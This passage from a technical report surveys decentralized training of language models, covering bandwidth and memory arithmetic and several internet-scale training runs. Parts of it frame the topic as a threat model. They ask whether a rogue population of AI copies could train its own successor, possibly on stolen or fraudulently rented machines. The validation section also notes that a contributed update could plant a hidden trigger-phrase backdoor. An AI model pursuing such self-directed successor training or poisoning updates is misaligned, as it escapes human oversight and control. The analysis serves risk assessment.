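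- After the inner steps, they average their newest pseudo-gradients and have to wait for the result. They can do this cheaply in pairs, or skip it.

Each replica then applies its pseudo-gradient to the averaged weights from the background step. The updates are all current, unlike in Streaming DiLoCo, where replicas merge updates that are a few steps out of date. However, the replicas start each round from slightly different weights, which makes their pseudo-gradients noisier.

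For a simplified version with basic optimizers, the researchers proved a limit on how far apart the replicas can drift. The limit is proportional to F = 1 + ρ₂ ÷ (1 − ρ₁), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of squared disagreement left after the background average and the blocking average. Each ρ is 0 for a perfect average and 1 for no average. Ordinary DiLoCo has F = 1. With a perfect background average and no blocking average, F = 2, so removing all the waiting only doubles the limit. But if the background average removes almost none of the disagreement, ρ₁ approaches 1 and the limit grows without bound.

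In real runs, the distances between replicas followed the order that the formula predicts, but training quality did not track those distances, so the proof is only a rough guide. On models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, the method kept chips much busier than DiLoCo did, and Koneputugodage and colleagues describe its training progress as ranging from comparable to closely matching. Replicas still average all their weights in the background, so the method reduces waiting time but not traffic. The researchers left out compression to isolate the effect of the new scheme.

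### Decoupled DiLoCo

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a training method in which replicas no longer have to keep pace with one another. The team wanted to keep enormous clusters running despite constant hardware failures, but slow and unreliable machines are an even bigger problem for scattered compute.

The team calls each replica, together with the chips that train it, a learner. A central program called the syncer keeps the master copy of the weights and performs the outer steps. It runs on ordinary processors, which are cheaper and more stable than AI chips. The model has 24 fragments, and the syncer updates one at every step.

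1. After each inner step, every learner reports how many steps and tokens it has completed since its last update. It then carries on training without waiting for a reply.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was a single learner.
3. If time remains before the learners need the result, the syncer waits a little longer so that more of them can take part. The team calls this the grace window.
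4. The syncer collects the fragment from every learner that has reported and averages their changes. It weights each learner by tokens × (tokens ÷ steps).
5. It applies the Nesterov outer step and sends the new fragment to all the learners, which overwrite their own copies when it arrives.

Under this weighting, a learner that has processed twice as many tokens as another counts four times as much if it took the same number of steps, and twice as much if it took twice as many steps. A failed learner counts for nothing until it returns. After a long absence, it copies the model weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner while the rest continue training.

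The team also had the syncer average the lengths and directions of the learners' pseudo-gradients separately for most of the model. The pseudo-gradients are almost at right angles to one another, so an ordinary average of eight is only about 35% as long as each one (1 ÷ √8). With 16 learners, separate averaging raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5.

To test resilience, the team assumed that each chip fails about once a year, which means one fails every 26 seconds in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. The team simulated these failures, then shrank the batches in its real training runs, on roughly a thousand chips, to match the share of chips lost in the simulation. The table shows the share of cluster time that went into useful training. "Elastic" data parallelism pauses to reorganize after a failure, then continues without the failed chips.

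| Simulated chips | Data parallelism | Elastic data parallelism | Decoupled, 8 learners | Decoupled, 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

A failure stops only the learner it hits, so with eight learners the other seven keep going. Model quality hardly dropped. After training on a trillion tokens with failures as frequent as those of 1.2 million chips, a 5-billion-parameter model trained by eight learners averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for the model trained with elastic data parallelism.

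The same number of failures would occur among about 3,300 machines that each broke down once a day, which is closer to what a scattered run might face. The comparison is limited because Google's chips sat in a few large groups. If every scattered machine or site were its own learner, a run might have hundreds or thousands of learners, but the team tested no more than 16.

The team then mixed two generations of Google's TPU chips, so that the slowest learners ran 18% behind the fastest, and added further random differences in speed. The quorum and the grace window both mattered:

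| Rule | Useful time | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all 8 learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for 1, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for 1, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the syncer often merged the work of only one learner at a time, and the model was much worse. A scattered run whose machines differ widely in speed would have to wait longer for the slow ones or lose much of their contribution.

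Learners can also join partway through. In one test, the team increased the number of learners from 4 to 16 for half of the run's compute. This cut the training time to 62% of the original, compared with 80% for data parallelism with the same extra chips. With only a few extra chips, data parallelism took longer than with none, because adding a replica interrupts the whole run.

Decoupled DiLoCo's only test over real long-distance links used a 12-billion-parameter model and eight learners in four US regions. The learners ran at about the same speed as in a single data centre, while data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. The test was also distributed rather than decentralized training, since Google owned every site. Independent owners would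 have to agree on who runs the syncer, give it a good connection and trust it with the master copy of the model.

### Bits per day for a 10-billion-parameter model

The nodes that trained INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model, took 100 inner steps in the roughly 38 minutes between synchronizations, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a node that never had to wait would complete about 38 rounds, or 3,800 steps, in a day.

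With plain data parallelism and 32-bit gradients, each message is 10 billion × 32 = 320 billion bits, and a replica sends 3,800 of them a day. The table then applies one reduction in traffic at a time. It counts each message once, as if the replicas sent their updates to a server.

| Method | Bits per parameter | Messages a day | Sent per day | Average upload speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 32 | 3,800 | 1,216 trillion bits (152 TB) | 14 Gbps |
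| Synchronizing every 100 steps | 32 | 38 | 12 trillion bits (1.5 TB) | 141 Mbps |
| The same, with 8-bit updates | 8 | 38 | 3 trillion bits (380 GB) | 35 Mbps |
| The same, with SparseLoCo-level compression | 0.27 | 38 | 0.1 trillion bits (13 GB) | 1.2 Mbps |

A home connection with 60 Mbps of upload could keep up with the last two rows of the table. The sparse message takes 45 seconds to send, but each message with 8-bit updates takes 22 minutes. A node that stopped training to send the 8-bit updates would be idle for more than a third of the day. Overlapping communication with training would avoid most of that idle time.

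The last row looks less favourable without a server. Replicas can add dense updates together as they pass them around a ring, so each replica sends about two messages' worth of data however many take part. Sparse updates from different replicas cover different parameters, so each replica has to pass on everyone else's message separately. By this arithmetic, a ring of more than about 60 replicas would send more data with SparseLoCo than with dense 8-bit updates. A server spares the replicas this extra uploading, but somebody has to provide it, and its connection must handle every replica's messages.

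### How much of a barrier bandwidth still is

Together, the savings in the example cut traffic nearly 12,000-fold. In theory, that would reduce the 5,000 years of communication for DeepSeek-V3 over home connections to about five months. Rented servers with 10 Gbps links needed only a 32-fold cut, so synchronizing every 100 steps would be enough without compression. Link speed is therefore a weak reason to think a large run is impossible for people who can rent good servers.

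Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion by extrapolating from INTELLECT-1, which used only 100 inner steps and 8-bit updates. If its nodes had sent a quarter of the values in 4 bits each, the same links could have supported a model eight times larger, which would need 64 times the compute for compute-optimal training. Overlapping communication with training might double the model's size again. Together, these estimates imply a model of 160 billion parameters trained with about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over four times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubted that bandwidth would limit decentralized training soon, but warned that many of the techniques are untested at scale or in combination and that some will fail.

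Communication savings that work separately can fail when combined. In Sarfi and colleagues' experiments, sparsification and outer momentum worked poorly together until they replaced the momentum. Rounding updates to 2 bits did no harm in their tests with error feedback, but Decoupled DiLoCo reports that 2-bit updates raised the loss by 32%, compared with only 0.09% for 4-bit updates. Error feedback probably explains much of the difference between the two 2-bit results, but it may be awkward to use on unreliable machines, because if a replica disappears for good, the changes it has stored but not yet sent are lost.

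The 12,000-fold figure also combines results from different settings. SparseLoCo's main comparison used 15 inner steps, not 100, and models a twentieth the size of the one in the example. Decoupled DiLoCo compared model quality only up to 9 billion parameters. A run on thousands of home computers would need long gaps between messages, very sparse updates, background communication and tolerance for missing machines, and none of these experiments combined all four.

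## Fitting a large successor onto small machines

DiLoCo and its later versions reduce the traffic between replicas, but each node still needs enough memory to train a whole replica. Training a model takes roughly 14 times as much memory as running it at 8-bit precision, so a machine with just enough memory to run an AI system cannot train a successor of the same size. Workarounds either split the model across several machines or train only part of it.

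### Memory per parameter

To run a model, a chip mainly needs memory for the weights, which take up 2 bytes per parameter in 16-bit precision or 1 byte in 8-bit. Training also requires storing a gradient for each parameter and, with AdamW, running averages of that gradient and its square.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training runs on many small clusters, each with its own replica of the model. The last column below, calculated from Rahman's figures, is each cluster's chip memory divided by the size of the model it held.

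| Cluster | Chip memory | Model | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 91 billion | 14.1 |
| 16 GH200s | 2,304 GB | 160 billion | 14.4 |
| 50 A100s | 4,000 GB | 250 billion | 16.0 |

These totals fit a common memory layout. The working weight and its gradient can take 1 byte each on the newer H100s and GH200s, but need 2 bytes each on A100s. The other 12 bytes hold a 32-bit copy of the weight and AdamW's two averages.

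Real runs need more memory than this, because a chip must also store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reported in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* that DiLoCo needed 55 GB per chip for a 2.1-billion-parameter model, or about 26 bytes per parameter.

A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of chip memory. That is barely enough to run a 640-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, and enough to train only about 46 billion parameters, one-fourteenth as many. If each copy in a population runs on a machine that barely holds it, plain DiLoCo can't train a successor of even the same size. A much smaller successor might still be better if the training recipe had improved enough, though training a small model on ever more text brings diminishing returns. The machines running 14 copies have enough combined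 memory to train one full-size replica, but they would have to act as a single worker over slow links.

### Whether current models fit on a rented server

In the forum debate about rogue AIs, Greenblatt guessed that a model's weights might take up 5 terabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, too much for one server with eight H100s. That implies 10 trillion parameters. The table shows how many such servers each model would need to hold its weights or its training state, excluding working memory.

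| Model | Run at 4 bits | Run at 8 bits | Train at 14 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant AI's model, 72 billion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Greenblatt's example, 10 trillion | 8 | 16 | 219 |

Rahman describes Llama 3.1 405B as the published open model with the most training compute. One rented server can run it, so Greenblatt's claim is wrong for open models of that size. It may be right for the leading companies' 2026 models, whose parameter counts are secret. The chips in Nvidia's newer GB200 racks have 192 GB each, so eight of them could train a model of about 110 billion parameters, and four servers of eight could hold the 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. Training takes much more memory than running a model. Even DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, would need 15 of the H100 servers to train a single replica.

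### Splitting the layers among machines

A node can fit a larger model by offloading, which means moving data from the chip to ordinary memory until the chip needs it. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) compared offloading with their own version of pipeline parallelism on 16 machines, each with one V100 (an older Nvidia chip) and a 500 Mbps link. Offloading was faster with narrower layers, but with four layers as wide as GPT-3's, it took 273 minutes to process a large batch, while the pipeline took 168 minutes, or 187 with long network delays. Offloading also needed 190 GB of ordinary memory at its peak.

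Each machine in a pipeline holds a group of layers, called a stage, and passes its results, called activations, to the next machine. Unlike DiLoCo's replicas, these machines cannot work alone for hundreds of steps, because each stage needs the previous stage's activations for the same tokens, and gradients must pass back through the stages in reverse order.

SWARM adapts the pipeline to unreliable machines by assigning several of them to each stage. Software sends each small batch to whichever machine in the next stage has the least accumulated work, so faster machines receive more batches. If a machine fails, its batch goes to another in the same stage. Every few minutes, a machine from the least busy stage can move to the busiest one and download that stage's weights. In a simulation based on 32 hours of real machine arrivals and departures, these moves kept throughput at 96% of the best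 possible, compared with 83% without them.

Ryabinin and colleagues also argued that slow links matter less for larger models. Suppose a stage multiplies an n × n matrix of inputs by an n × n matrix of weights. This takes about n³ operations, but the result has only n² numbers to send. Doubling n therefore multiplies the computation by eight and the traffic by four, which gives the link twice as long to send each number. They called this the square-cube law and tested it by measuring how busy V100s stayed over 500 Mbps links:

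| Width of the layers | No added delay | 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (BERT base) | 18% | 3% |
| 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 82% | 60% |
| 4,096, three layers per machine, 8-bit messages | 90% | 72% |

The law depends on layer width, so it doesn't help Long's idea of reaching a trillion parameters by adding layers, if each new layer needs its own machine. Wide layers can also be too large for a consumer card. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers has about 1.8 billion parameters. At 14 to 16 bytes per parameter, training one layer takes 25 to 29 GB, more than a 24 GB card holds. Long's figure of 2 GB for a layer of Llama 3 70B includes only its weights. Training that layer would take about 14 to 16 GB, which still fits on a 24 GB card but leaves much less room for intermediate results.

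SWARM's main experiment trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud servers, each with a T4 (a low-power Nvidia chip), over links of less than 200 Mbps. Its progress was similar to that of an ordinary data-parallel run on 128 A100s. The model had only 1.01 billion parameters because groups of 16 layers shared weights. It took as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model but needed far less memory, so the experiment is weak evidence about fitting large models onto small machines.

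The shared layers also made the network seem less of a bottleneck. With them, the T4s reached 92% of the speed they would have had on a perfect network, and the A100s reached 66%. With ordinary layers, those figures fell to 46% and 32%. Faster chips lose more of their speed because they finish computing sooner and then wait for data.

### Compressing the traffic between stages

Compressing activations is harder than compressing DiLoCo's updates because an error in one stage's output feeds into every later stage and can grow with depth. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) found in *Subspace Networks* that standard methods failed to train a model at 100-fold compression. The team works at Pluralis, which uses the name Protocol Models for models trained with its own method.

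The method relies on the way a Transformer's layers add their results to a running total for each token. Suppose the total has 4,096 numbers, but the layers may add to it only along 40 fixed directions. The sender can then describe everything the layers have added with 40 numbers, about a hundredth as many. Let X be the running total, E the part that comes from the token itself and its position, and U the list of 40 directions:

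- the sender transmits (X − E)U
- the receiver computes (X − E)UUᵀ + E, which equals X

Most of E does not lie along the 40 directions, so each machine looks up token values in a fixed table it stores. Gradients travel back through the same directions. A modified AdamW keeps one of the main weight matrices within the allowed directions, which are adjusted every 500 steps.

Ramasinghe and colleagues call the compression lossless because the receiver recovers X exactly. The restriction still limits what the layers can learn. They argue that this does little harm because the relevant matrices drift towards a small number of directions anyway when AdamW trains them. The published tests support this for small models:

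- A 2-billion-parameter model ran on eight A10G chips (mid-range Nvidia chips with 24 GB each) over simulated 80 Mbps links. It processed 592 tokens a second, compared with 603 over 100 Gbps links and 36 over the slow links without compression.
- An 8-billion-parameter model ran on 64 L4 chips (low-power chips) in four regions of the world, with real links of 60 to 350 Mbps. It trained as fast as in a single region, while the same model without compression was 13 times slower.
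- The researchers checked quality at the compute-optimal amount of data only for a 640-million-parameter model. Its perplexity was 12.53, slightly better than the 12.61 of the uncompressed version.

Pluralis later used the technique in a public training run. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), also from Pluralis, calls decentralized pipeline training "now well established". This overstates the evidence, since the method's published tests stop at 8 billion parameters.

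A rival company, Macrocosmos AI, instead put small trainable networks at the boundaries between stages. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026) used one network to compress 4,096 numbers into 32 before sending, a 128-fold reduction, and another to expand them afterwards. Their 2-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 21.77 after 26 billion tokens, against 21.75 without compression. Over an 80 Mbps link, it ran at 90% of the speed of an uncompressed model on a 10 Gbps link. They also reported better results than Pluralis's method, but they tested their own implementation of it because no official code was available.

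The near-equal perplexities understate how much compression hurts the model, because the compressed model used the newer Muon optimizer while the uncompressed one used AdamW. Aboudib and colleagues found that an uncompressed model learns faster with Muon, but chose the AdamW version as their target. They also found that Muon spreads a model's activations over more directions, which makes them harder to compress. Muon worked best in the tests of DiLoCo with many replicas, so developers planning a scattered run might have to choose between the optimizer that works well across many sites and the one that makes activations easier to compress.

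For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, divided among 15 servers with eight H100s each, a rough calculation shows how much compression matters.

- Each server performs about 6 × 37 billion ÷ 15 = 14.8 billion operations per token.
- At 40% of their rated speed, eight H100s perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough for some 214,000 tokens.
- DeepSeek-V3's running total has 7,168 numbers per token, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits. A server would have to send 3.1 gigabytes a second, or about 25 Gbps, with as much gradient traffic coming back.
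- Compressing this 100-fold would bring it down to about 250 Mbps.

A 10 Gbps link would leave the servers idle more than half the time without compression. Compression would make ordinary server connections sufficient, if the method works on a model over 80 times larger than any in these tests. Neither company's tests used a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3.

Nobody knows how much quality such a run would lose. In a deliberately pessimistic case, Rahman assumed that compression across eight stages makes a run 56% as efficient. If the losses compound at each boundary, a 15-stage run would be about a third as efficient. Pluralis's and Macrocosmos's results suggest a far smaller loss, but both companies have a commercial interest in the method.

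A large run would also need several of these pipelines, synchronized with something like DiLoCo. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined Pluralis's compression with SparseLoCo on models of 178 million to 1 billion parameters and described the loss in model quality as modest. Compressing activations in only some replicas gave better results than compressing them in all. A network with both well-connected servers and weaker machines could therefore let its best servers train without that loss.

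### Dividing a model by expert

In SPES, Zhang and colleagues' method for training mixture-of-experts models, every node holds the whole model but trains only a few of the experts, along with the parts that all tokens use. The node's other experts stay frozen. When the nodes synchronize, they average the shared parts and copy each expert from the node that trained it.

A node stores four numbers for each parameter it trains (the weight, its gradient and AdamW's two averages) but only one for each frozen parameter. For the 2.1-billion-parameter model, this reduced memory use from 55 GB to 35 GB per chip, so the model fitted on 48 GB cards. Total traffic fell by a third. Every node still holds all the weights, which limits the memory saving. If each number takes 4 bytes, SPES can at best train a model a quarter as large as the one the same machine could run at 8 bits. This is better than one-fourteenth,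 but the machine still can't train a successor as large as the model it runs.

Freezing experts also wastes data, since a token that goes to a frozen expert does not improve it. Zhang and colleagues therefore moved each expert slightly towards the four experts most similar to it every 300 steps early in training. This raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average test score from 49.0 to 51.0, compared with 50.0 for centralized training and 49.8 for DiLoCo. The largest model they trained from scratch had 7 billion parameters, while a 9-billion-parameter version started from an existing smaller model.

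Zhang and colleagues describe the 2-billion-parameter run as taking place over the internet, but its nodes had 17 Gbps Ethernet links. The nodes in the 7-billion-parameter run had 13 Gbps links, and each uploaded 9.8 GB per round. That upload takes about 6 seconds at 13 Gbps, but 22 minutes on a 60 Mbps home connection.

Other designs store different experts on different machines, so no machine needs to hold the whole model. Epoch AI cites learning@home, a 2020 proposal of this kind. Tokens must travel to the machines that hold their experts, and Ryabinin and colleagues put the minimum bandwidth for that approach at 1 Gbps.

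### Training a small set of added weights

Adapters are small sets of new weights attached to a frozen model. The best-known kind is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced for fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With B at 4,096 × 16 and A at 16 × 4,096, the adapter has 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many.

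For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained parameters 10,000-fold, from 175 billion to about 17.5 million. Replicas that synchronized only these weights would send 70 megabytes each time at 32 bits per number, which takes about 9 seconds over a 60 Mbps link. Memory use fell only threefold, because the chips still had to hold the frozen weights. A machine that barely fits a copy at 8 bits would therefore need to free space, for instance by storing the frozen weights at 4 bits. It could then train an adapter for a model as large as the one it runs, without splitting that model across machines.

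However, BA can change each matrix in only a few directions, 16 in this example. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on four families of models, but they were adapting those models to particular tasks. Making a model more capable in general may require larger changes. Adapters can also be used for pretraining. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) cites a method called LTE that trained models from scratch by training many LoRA-style adapters in parallel. A population could similarly accumulate small changes by repeatedly merging finished adapters into the weights and training new ones. Each round would still need data or feedback from which a model already at the population's level could learn.

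## What training runs over the internet have achieved

Start-ups have been pretraining models over the internet since 2024. Their largest model with published test results, Covenant-72B, is about as good as a leading open model from 2023 and was trained with roughly a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models of 2025. The two best-documented runs, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, merged the work of at most 14 and 20 participants at a time, respectively, and nearly all of these participants used data-centre servers.

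### The main runs

The table lists the runs by date, with FLOP calculated from the 6ND formula. Where possible, the last column gives the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing would earn about 25%. Those scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which tested the models under the same conditions, without worked examples. Pluralis lists its own runs in *What is Agora?*

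| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Links | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Oct–Nov 2024 | 10B | 1T | 6 × 10²² | 30 contributors, up to 14 nodes at once | 0.5–4 Gbps | MMLU 32.7 |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40B | 1.2T | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only | Internet | MMLU 24.2 |
| Node0-7.5B | Sept 2025 | 7.5B | 36.6B | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer-grade chips | Internet | Only partly trained |
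| Covenant-72B | Reported March 2026 | 72B | 1.1T | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, up to 20 per round | 500 Mbps down, 110 Mbps up, as reported | MMLU 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6B | about 500B | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributor nodes, plus Pluralis's own | Hundreds of Mbps | Loss close to a centralized run |
| Pluralis-13B | Sept 2026 | 13B | 62.4B | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Home and cloud machines | Internet | Systems test |

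Parameter count is a poor measure of how much training a model has had. Node0-7.5B and Pluralis-13B were each trained on about 5 tokens per parameter, a quarter of the compute-optimal amount. Neither of the runs that finished after Covenant-72B used nearly as much compute as it did.

More compute also does not guarantee a better model. Nous Research's Consilience 40B used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven of Lidin and colleagues' tests, and scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Lidin and colleagues, most of whom work for a competitor, tested a checkpoint from the project's first run and did not explain the poor result. Slow links may not be the cause, since the two models also differed in data, design and optimizer.

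### INTELLECT-1

The run began with 4 nodes and grew to 14, each with eight H100s. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe machines in up to eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia. After every 100 inner steps, or about 38 minutes, the nodes averaged their 8-bit pseudo-gradients around a ring. The time this took depended mostly on distance:

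| Location of nodes | Median synchronization | Time spent computing | Share of chips' rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | none | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| Three continents | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

In a ring of 14, each node sends nearly twice the size of the 10-gigabyte update, or about 150 billion bits. Doing that in 469 seconds requires only about 320 Mbps, less than the slowest link that Jaghouar and colleagues report, so slow points in the ring probably determined how long the exchange took. Fast connections sometimes became slow for no apparent reason, and some global rounds took twice the median time. The team's software kept measuring the links and chose the order of nodes that made the slowest link in the ring as fast as possible.

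The run lasted 42 days. About six nodes working continuously at 36% of their rated speed could have done the same amount of training in that time, so the peak of 14 nodes overstates the run's average size.

The finished model was respectable but not outstanding for its size. Given five worked examples per question, it scored 37.5 on MMLU. Meta's original LLaMA models, which also trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored 35.1 with 7 billion parameters and 46.9 with 13 billion. Its data and training recipe differed too much from LLaMA's for this comparison to measure how much slow links lowered its score.

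Post-training raised INTELLECT-1's score to 49.9, but it partly used outputs from Llama 3.1 405B, a far stronger teacher model than a population building a successor would have.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI set out to train a larger model with participants it had not vetted. Each participant needed a server with at least eight B200s, enough to hold and train a full replica of the model. In every round, the replicas trained for a fixed 20 minutes, or 30 inner steps, then exchanged updates using SparseLoCo.

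The compression divides values into blocks of 4,096, and each replica sends only the 64 largest values in each block. Each value sent takes 14 bits, 2 for the value itself and 12 for its position in the block. The total is 896 bits per block, or 0.22 bits per parameter, which is 146 times less than sending every value in 32 bits. Because the replicas also communicate only once every 30 steps, each sends about 4,400 times less data than if it sent full gradients at every step.

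Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. INTELLECT-1's nodes needed several minutes to synchronize a model one-seventh the size. However, the 70-second figure is hard to reconcile with the link speeds Lidin and colleagues give, which are at most 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads.

- At 0.22 bits per parameter, an update to 72 billion parameters is about 15.8 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes.
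- Uploading it at 110 Mbps takes 143 seconds.
- Downloading the updates of 19 other participants at 500 Mbps takes about 10 minutes.

At those speeds, the chips would compute only about 62% of the time. The numbers fit much better if the limits were 110 and 500 mega*bytes* per second, because the upload would then take 18 seconds and the downloads 75. If so, the 94.5% figure applies to servers with links of several gigabits per second, which are available in data centres but not in most homes.

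The resulting model comes close to two models of similar size that other developers trained in ordinary clusters:

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T |
| FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
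| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B matched Llama-2-70B on some tests with a little over half the compute. This isn't evidence that scattered training is more efficient, because Covenant AI used newer training data, including a final phase with instructions, code and mathematics. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. They then trained the model further for conversation, offline. The resulting version scored 63.9 on a test of grade-school mathematics, against 79.0 for K2's chat version, but did better than K2 on harder mathematics.

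The team also had to adjust the run by hand. Fewer participants joined than planned, so the team extended the schedule by holding the inner learning rate constant for 13,500 steps. When progress began to stall late in training, the team restored it by cutting the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65.

### Training a model that no participant could hold

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B required every node to hold a full copy of the model, which excludes nearly all consumer hardware. Pluralis instead splits its models into stages. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B with the model split into seven stages. As in SWARM, several machines hold each stage, and software routes batches around failed machines. Machines in the same stage keep their weights similar by averaging a small fraction of them in the background.

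At 14 bytes per parameter, training an 8.6-billion-parameter model takes about 120 gigabytes of memory, as much as five 24-gigabyte consumer cards hold. The run therefore shows that machines on the internet can jointly train a model too large for most of them to train alone. Avraham and colleagues report that its loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run, and that it processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a server with H100s.

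The 330 contributor nodes, most of which had consumer chips, may have done little of the work. Early in the run, Pluralis's public dashboard attributed 92% of the computing power to the company's own machines and 8% to contributors, though the split may have changed later. Judging by its reported speed and efficiency, the whole swarm had a rated computing power of about 40,000 trillion operations a second, equal to roughly 41 H100s.

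Large numbers of small machines have not yet produced a large training run. Node0-7.5B used more people's hardware, with over 1,700 consumer-grade chips around the world by Pluralis's count, but only about a sixteenth of the compute of Pluralis-8B.

### Checking contributions from strangers

INTELLECT-1 and Consilience accepted only approved participants. Covenant-72B was open to anyone with suitable hardware, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor, so people had a reason to submit fake or copied work. The project used a system called Gauntlet to decide whose updates to accept.

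1. Each participant trains on assigned data and uploads its compressed update to online storage that the others can read.
2. A program called the validator quickly checks every participant, for instance to see whether its copy of the model still matches the shared one.
3. For a sample of participants, the validator applies the update to the model and measures how much the prediction error falls on a small amount of text.
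4. It compares the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. If the update helps more with the other text, the participant gets a negative score, since it may have skipped its own data or copied someone else's update.
5. The validator combines these results with earlier rounds into a ranking and picks up to 20 updates.
6. The system scales the chosen updates by their median size before averaging, so that one abnormally large update cannot dominate.

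In an average round, 24.4 participants submitted updates and the model used 16.9 of them, so about 30% of the submitted work was wasted. The 94.5% figure doesn't account for this waste. Some of it was deliberate, because the surplus participants served as replacements when others dropped out.

These tests are better at catching laziness than sabotage. In principle, an update could improve predictions on ordinary text and also train the model to misbehave when a rare phrase appears in its input. Testing on a small sample of text would be unlikely to reveal that misbehavior.

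Pluralis lets anyone apply to contribute a machine, but every machine has to go through a single service called the Authorizer. It checks the machine's software, assigns the machine to a stage that is short of capacity and limits how quickly new machines join. Nous Research's network, Psyche, uses the Solana blockchain to keep its nodes in agreement. The company's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a 36-billion-parameter model that it post-trained on Psyche, with nodes in several data centres.

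Cooperating copies of an AI would need fewer of these checks, but they would still have to detect faulty hardware. If outsiders had access to some of the machines, the copies also could not rule out falsified updates.

### When participants leave

Each INTELLECT-1 node sent a signal every two seconds, and the software removed any node that sent none for six seconds. If a node failed during averaging, the others tried again without it. When a new node joined, the whole run paused, usually for 30 to 60 minutes, while it copied the model from another node. Jaghouar and colleagues had tried letting training continue during the copying, but the new nodes' loss then rose briefly.

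The run coped well when nodes left one at a time. When 4 of its 12 nodes disappeared together, the team chose to go back to a saved checkpoint because training might have become unstable. A population using stolen or fraudulently rented machines might face this problem more often, since an investigation or a change at one hosting company could remove many machines at once.

Participants in Covenant-72B did not connect to each other directly. They shared updates through online storage, so a missing machine did not hold up the others, and the rewards attracted replacements. Pluralis-8B had the most turnover, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days, or one change about every 45 minutes. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging, and that it recovered once the system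 removed the failing machines.

### Runs by one owner and unverified claims

Some evidence cited for decentralized training, such as Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo across four regions, comes from companies that own all the sites. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes both purpose-built "scale-across" networks that join buildings, campuses or regions and Google's Virgo network, which treats a whole campus as one system.

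An earlier 15-billion-parameter run by Nous falls between these company projects and the open runs. The machines belonged to several organizations, but VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model* lists Oracle, Lambda Labs and Crusoe Cloud, which all run data centres, among the suppliers.

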